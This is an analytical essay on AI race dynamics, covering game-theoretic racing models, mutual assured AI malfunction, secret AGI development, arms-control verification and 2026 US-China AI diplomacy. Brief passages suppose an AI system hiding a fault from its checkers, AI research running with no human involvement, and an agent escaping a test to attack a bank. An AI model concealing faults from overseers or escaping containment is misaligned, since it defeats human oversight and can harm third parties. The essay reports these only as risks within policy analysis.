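The race for the atomic bomb happened only once, so historians can't compare it with a version in which each side knew what the other was doing. Mathematical models allow that comparison, though only for very simplified races. In the best-known model of an AI race, teams often take more risks when they know more about each other.

### Racing with and without knowledge

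*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

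Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* when a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

Suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with *µ* = 2 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number under the formulas. The leader chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader could lose by staying at 0.75, because its rival could overtake it by cutting its own safety below 0.45. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the rival could draw level only by taking no precautions. This raises the risk of disaster to 70%.

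But if the weaker team's capability is only 0.2, public knowledge has the opposite effect. The leader sees that nobody can catch it, chooses complete safety and brings the risk down from 25% to zero. Knowledge makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Over all possible pairs of teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
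|---|---|---|---|
| ***µ* = 2, high enmity (*e* = 1)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***µ* = 2, lower enmity (*e* = 0.5)** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| ***µ* = 1, high enmity (*e* = 1)** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| ***µ* = 1, lower enmity (*e* = 0.5)** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but companies that test their own models can't choose it, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Openness is less safe than secrecy when capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners (*µ* = 2), and safer when capability matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies.

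Enmity often matters more than information. With *µ* = 2, two hostile teams that keep their capabilities secret face a 33% risk, while two less hostile teams that reveal everything face 23%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If secrecy keeps enmity high, it could reduce safety overall.

The number of teams matters too. With *µ* = 2 and five hostile teams instead of two, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities, so a disclosure rule would make almost no difference to it.

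### When luck decides the winner

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, but research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its probability of winning is

*P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))*

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 86% when it is 6 and over 99% when it is 20.

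When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by dropping safety precautions, so it keeps more of them. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and safer when it is below. In the less decisive races, a state that knows its rival's capability has less reason to take risks, while a weak state that doesn't know how strong its rival is may still take them in case the rival is weak too.

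It is hard to say which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when the remaining steps are well understood. Developers can now predict some of what a larger training run will achieve, which suggests a lead is worth a lot. But a new training method can still change who is ahead, and nobody has measured *m* for AI. Most estimates put the gap between public American and Chinese models at four to eight months, which could mean a close race or a lopsided one, depending on how fast the technology is moving.

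Both models originally assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits AI poorly, since several companies use powerful models internally at once and any of them could have an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter as well, states with high enmity put less effort into safety, because each bore the full burden of its own caution but shared the benefit.

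Four historical cases illustrate the results. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, sped up its own programme and launched one less than four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. States that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have mostly accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the "missile gap", Soviet boasts and American guesswork led the United States to think it was losing a race it was winning.

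These cases illustrate the argument more than they test it. South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built nuclear weapons even if they had known about South Africa's. By 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. It still expanded its force to more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of Soviet numbers can't explain most of that build-up.

In both models, "openness" also has the narrow meaning that rivals know each other's capabilities. Publishing code would change those capabilities, and publishing a safety technique that takes few resources would make caution less burdensome. A company could reasonably publish the safety technique while refusing to publish its code.

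### The dangers of not knowing

Neither model lets a frightened state attack its rival. Once attack is possible, ignorance becomes more dangerous than the table suggests.

A government that can't see what its rival is doing may plan for the worst. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues use his remark to show how uncertainty drives a race. An AI developer that wrongly assumes its rival has a much better undisclosed model may cut safety testing to catch up.

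Governments can also make the opposite mistake and be caught by surprise. DeepSeek's R1 model shocked senior American officials in January 2025, although the company worked in a competitive industry and published its results. A government that learns of a rival's progress late has less time to choose a measured response.

The worst outcome is a preventive attack. A government might think losing an AI race would be 30 times as bad as the conflict that sabotage might start. If the sabotage were certain to work, the government would prefer attacking to waiting whenever the chance of a dangerous secret project was above 1 in 30, or about 3%. In the earlier example, where a search for a hidden site found nothing, the probability that one existed was still 1% if the detection methods failed independently and 5% if they failed together. The government would wait at 1% and attack at 5%, and its analysts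 might be unable to tell which estimate was right.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to turn this temptation to attack into a source of stability. In their view, a state that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, so they expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

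Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. A worried state would start with spying, move on to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and strike data centres with missiles only as a last resort. If all states understand this escalation ladder, they have less reason to begin a bid for dominance that their rivals would wreck. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres away from cities, talk to each other about their limits and eventually inspect each other's sites, perhaps with the help of AI.

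All of this depends on states being able to see each other's projects. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

First, chips and data centres are easier to watch than algorithms, but better algorithms may matter just as much. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also miss a laboratory's breakthrough if it used few chips. Second, a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and leaders can agree on a response. Third, there are many laboratories to watch, some with several sites, and Arnold thinks Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate than American ones. Fourth, the spying could cause a crisis, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress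 can probably also steal its work.

Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened. With AI, nobody knows exactly when a project becomes a bid for world domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous whether or not states adopt their proposal, MAIM, because Russia or China would fear an American superintelligence either way. They argue that agreed warnings, inspections and limited sabotage would be safer than improvising in a panic. They also think deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how devastating it would have to be.

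Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections the final stage of progress to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave time to act. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

The reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is a weaker defence of the deterrent itself, because a threat to stop recursion will fail if nobody can tell when recursion has begun. Even METR, with access to private data inside Anthropic, couldn't say precisely how much AI was speeding up research there, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less information.

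Some limited responses, such as sabotage, may also fail to deter. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it has little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still force the state to spend heavily on defences and push it towards less provocative methods.

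An air gap, one such defence, would help protect a model from theft, but under MAIM it would also stop a rival's spies from seeing whether a project was dangerous, and would make cyberattacks harder. Data centres would still be easy to find and bomb, so an air gap could remove the mildest forms of sabotage and leave the most violent ones. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but a company has no obvious way to keep thieves out while letting a rival's observers in.

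### Too few people to check the work

Secrecy could also make a project less safe even without a foreign rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, argues this in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo expects the first company to build AGI to hide it for months while using it to build something better. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of the first group's worries to take seriously. Staff would notice and fix most failures before they did harm. But a capable system might hide a fault from the people checking it, and one such failure could be catastrophic. Even if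 the system worked as intended, the few people who controlled it would have enormous power over everyone else.

He guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after achieving it, but evidence from early 2026 suggests a gap of about two months. The government has since become involved in reviewing models privately, roughly as he expected, though it hasn't taken over their development.

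Kokotajlo once shared Bostrom's worry that openness would lead to a race won by a careless developer. He changed his mind because he came to think that the race was happening anyway and that China would find out about an American project even if the American public did not. During the Manhattan Project, Stalin knew about the atomic bomb while most of Congress did not.

He does not want companies to publish their weights. As a compromise, he proposes that the public learn what the best internal models can do, and that companies publish a safety case, a document arguing that a system is safe enough to use. He suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored online access to every model a company still uses internally. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

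Wider access would help rivals and thieves as well as honest critics. In an invented example, each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting a certain dangerous fault and a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of passing their access to a hostile government. A team of 30 would have a 3% chance of finding the fault and a 0.3% yearly chance of a leak. A group of 10,000 would almost certainly find the fault, but the yearly chance of a leak would be 63%. With 1,000 people, the chance of finding the fault would be 63% and the yearly chance of a leak 10%, which may be better than either extreme.

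The harm from a leak also depends on what leaks. Someone with online access to a model can't download its weights, but could use it for cyberattacks or train a cheaper model on its answers. Kokotajlo accepts that disclosure has downsides but thinks project leaders exaggerate them, since most of the information in a safety case doesn't help anyone build AI faster.

His claim that rivals will find out anyway is more convincing for China than for smaller competitors. A start-up or a rival American company has no intelligence service, so it could learn something new from a public list of internal test scores. Judging by the racing models, that could be harmful if the competitor learned it was just behind. Still, 30 insiders are very few people to catch a fault that an AI system may be concealing, and the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI now admit add only a handful more.

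### Why arms control is rare

If secrecy makes a race dangerous, the competitors might agree to inspect each other, but states very rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by giving inspectors enough access. The problem is that this access would also reveal other things the state wants to keep secret.

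An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would learn enough to gain by attacking or by building up its own arms. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected side can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

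They express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, it is

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the total benefit of an agreement, *G* is what the cheat would gain from succeeding and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat risks losing, and the right side is the incentive to cheat.

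If *S* = 10, *G* = 30, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.2, monitoring has to catch at least 37.5% of unfinished programmes per period. If the host can safely accept inspections that catch up to 50%, an agreement is possible at any detection rate between those figures. But if cheating works a little faster, with *λ* = 0.3, monitoring has to catch 71%, which is more than the host can safely accept, so the agreement is impossible.

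The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Privacy-preserving checks could therefore remove the main obstacle to inspections under an AI treaty.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors partly because it didn't want France or Germany to see how few weapons it had.

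Iraq, the most troubling case, shows how a government can mistake fear of spying for guilt. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected his life. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as proof that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman think better inspections would have prevented the war, but that may be too confident, since some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

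The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own weapons factories. The two sides settled on closer inspection of fewer places. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

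The trade-off doesn't explain everything. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe it was partly from what governments said during negotiations, and a government that doesn't want a treaty can always cite security as its reason. Domestic politics also affects when states reach agreements. In a more recent book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that states don't want to lose the civilian benefits of technologies like AI by restricting them.

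### Three secrets, three different bargains

How severe the trade-off would be for AI depends on what a developer is trying to hide.

If a developer's methods are widely known and only its model weights are secret, inspectors could check a limit on large training runs fairly safely, because none of them could memorise a file of several terabytes. They could count chips, read power meters and record fingerprints of network traffic. A ban on hidden copies of the weights would be much harder to check. A copy could sit on a few disks in any building, so inspectors would have to search a huge number of places and would see many unrelated secrets on the way. Copying is also so quick that they would probably arrive too late.

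A better training method may be short enough to explain in a conversation. An inspector who read the code or questioned a researcher could take it home, so the host would want to keep inspectors away from both. Inspectors could still count chips without learning the method, but the count would reveal less about a state's capabilities, because a state with a better method needs less computing power for the same result. A rule against automated AI research would be the hardest to verify without exposing secrets, since inspectors would have to look at the experiments themselves. A sealed room that repeats a calculation and reports only whether it followed the rules could help, but nobody has made one work for large training runs.

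Inspecting an AI cluster on a military base would raise the same problem as inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces. Inspectors might want to see only the chips, but they would have to pass guards, communications equipment and perhaps weapons to reach them. Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two nuclear agreements suggests a way to avoid this. Inspectors can check a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs at a few large plants, whereas checking a ban on turning the material into weapons could take them into many military bases. An AI agreement could similarly control chips and large training runs without restricting how militaries use finished models. That would make an agreement more likely, but it would also allow some of the uses that frighten people most.

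Secrecy makes these bargains harder in two ways. It puts more secrets in the same building, which makes it riskier to let anyone in. It also removes evidence that rivals could collect without permission. As long as Chinese companies publish their weights, American testers can measure what the models do without asking Beijing. If the companies stopped publishing them, the United States would need Chinese cooperation to learn the same facts, and an agreement that could have been simple would require inspectors.

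A neutral monitor could help, and Coe and Vaynman suggest one that would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be competent and impartial, and to keep what it saw secret. For AI, its security would also have to be good enough to keep out both countries' intelligence services.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments talked about AI far more in the autumn of 2026 than before, but have not yet agreed to check anything. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two countries discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite American accusations that China had stolen AI technology.

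Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day. As quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), neither statement mentions inspections or any other form of verification.

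The channel could still prevent some disasters. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, an American official could call to explain before Beijing treated it as an act of war. But Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, which a government that had ordered the attack would also give. A habit of honest calls about small incidents might make a later call about a large one more believable.

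The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this. Even a written promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from a weapon's hardware whether a person will approve each strike.

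The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, comes closer to verification. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Outside testing can check a finished model, but the signatories can decide when it is appropriate, and it wouldn't reveal a model that a company hadn't declared.

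Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Such oversight could include verification, but so far it has only been proposed. Governments would still have to decide who the overseers would be, which buildings they could enter and what they could take out.
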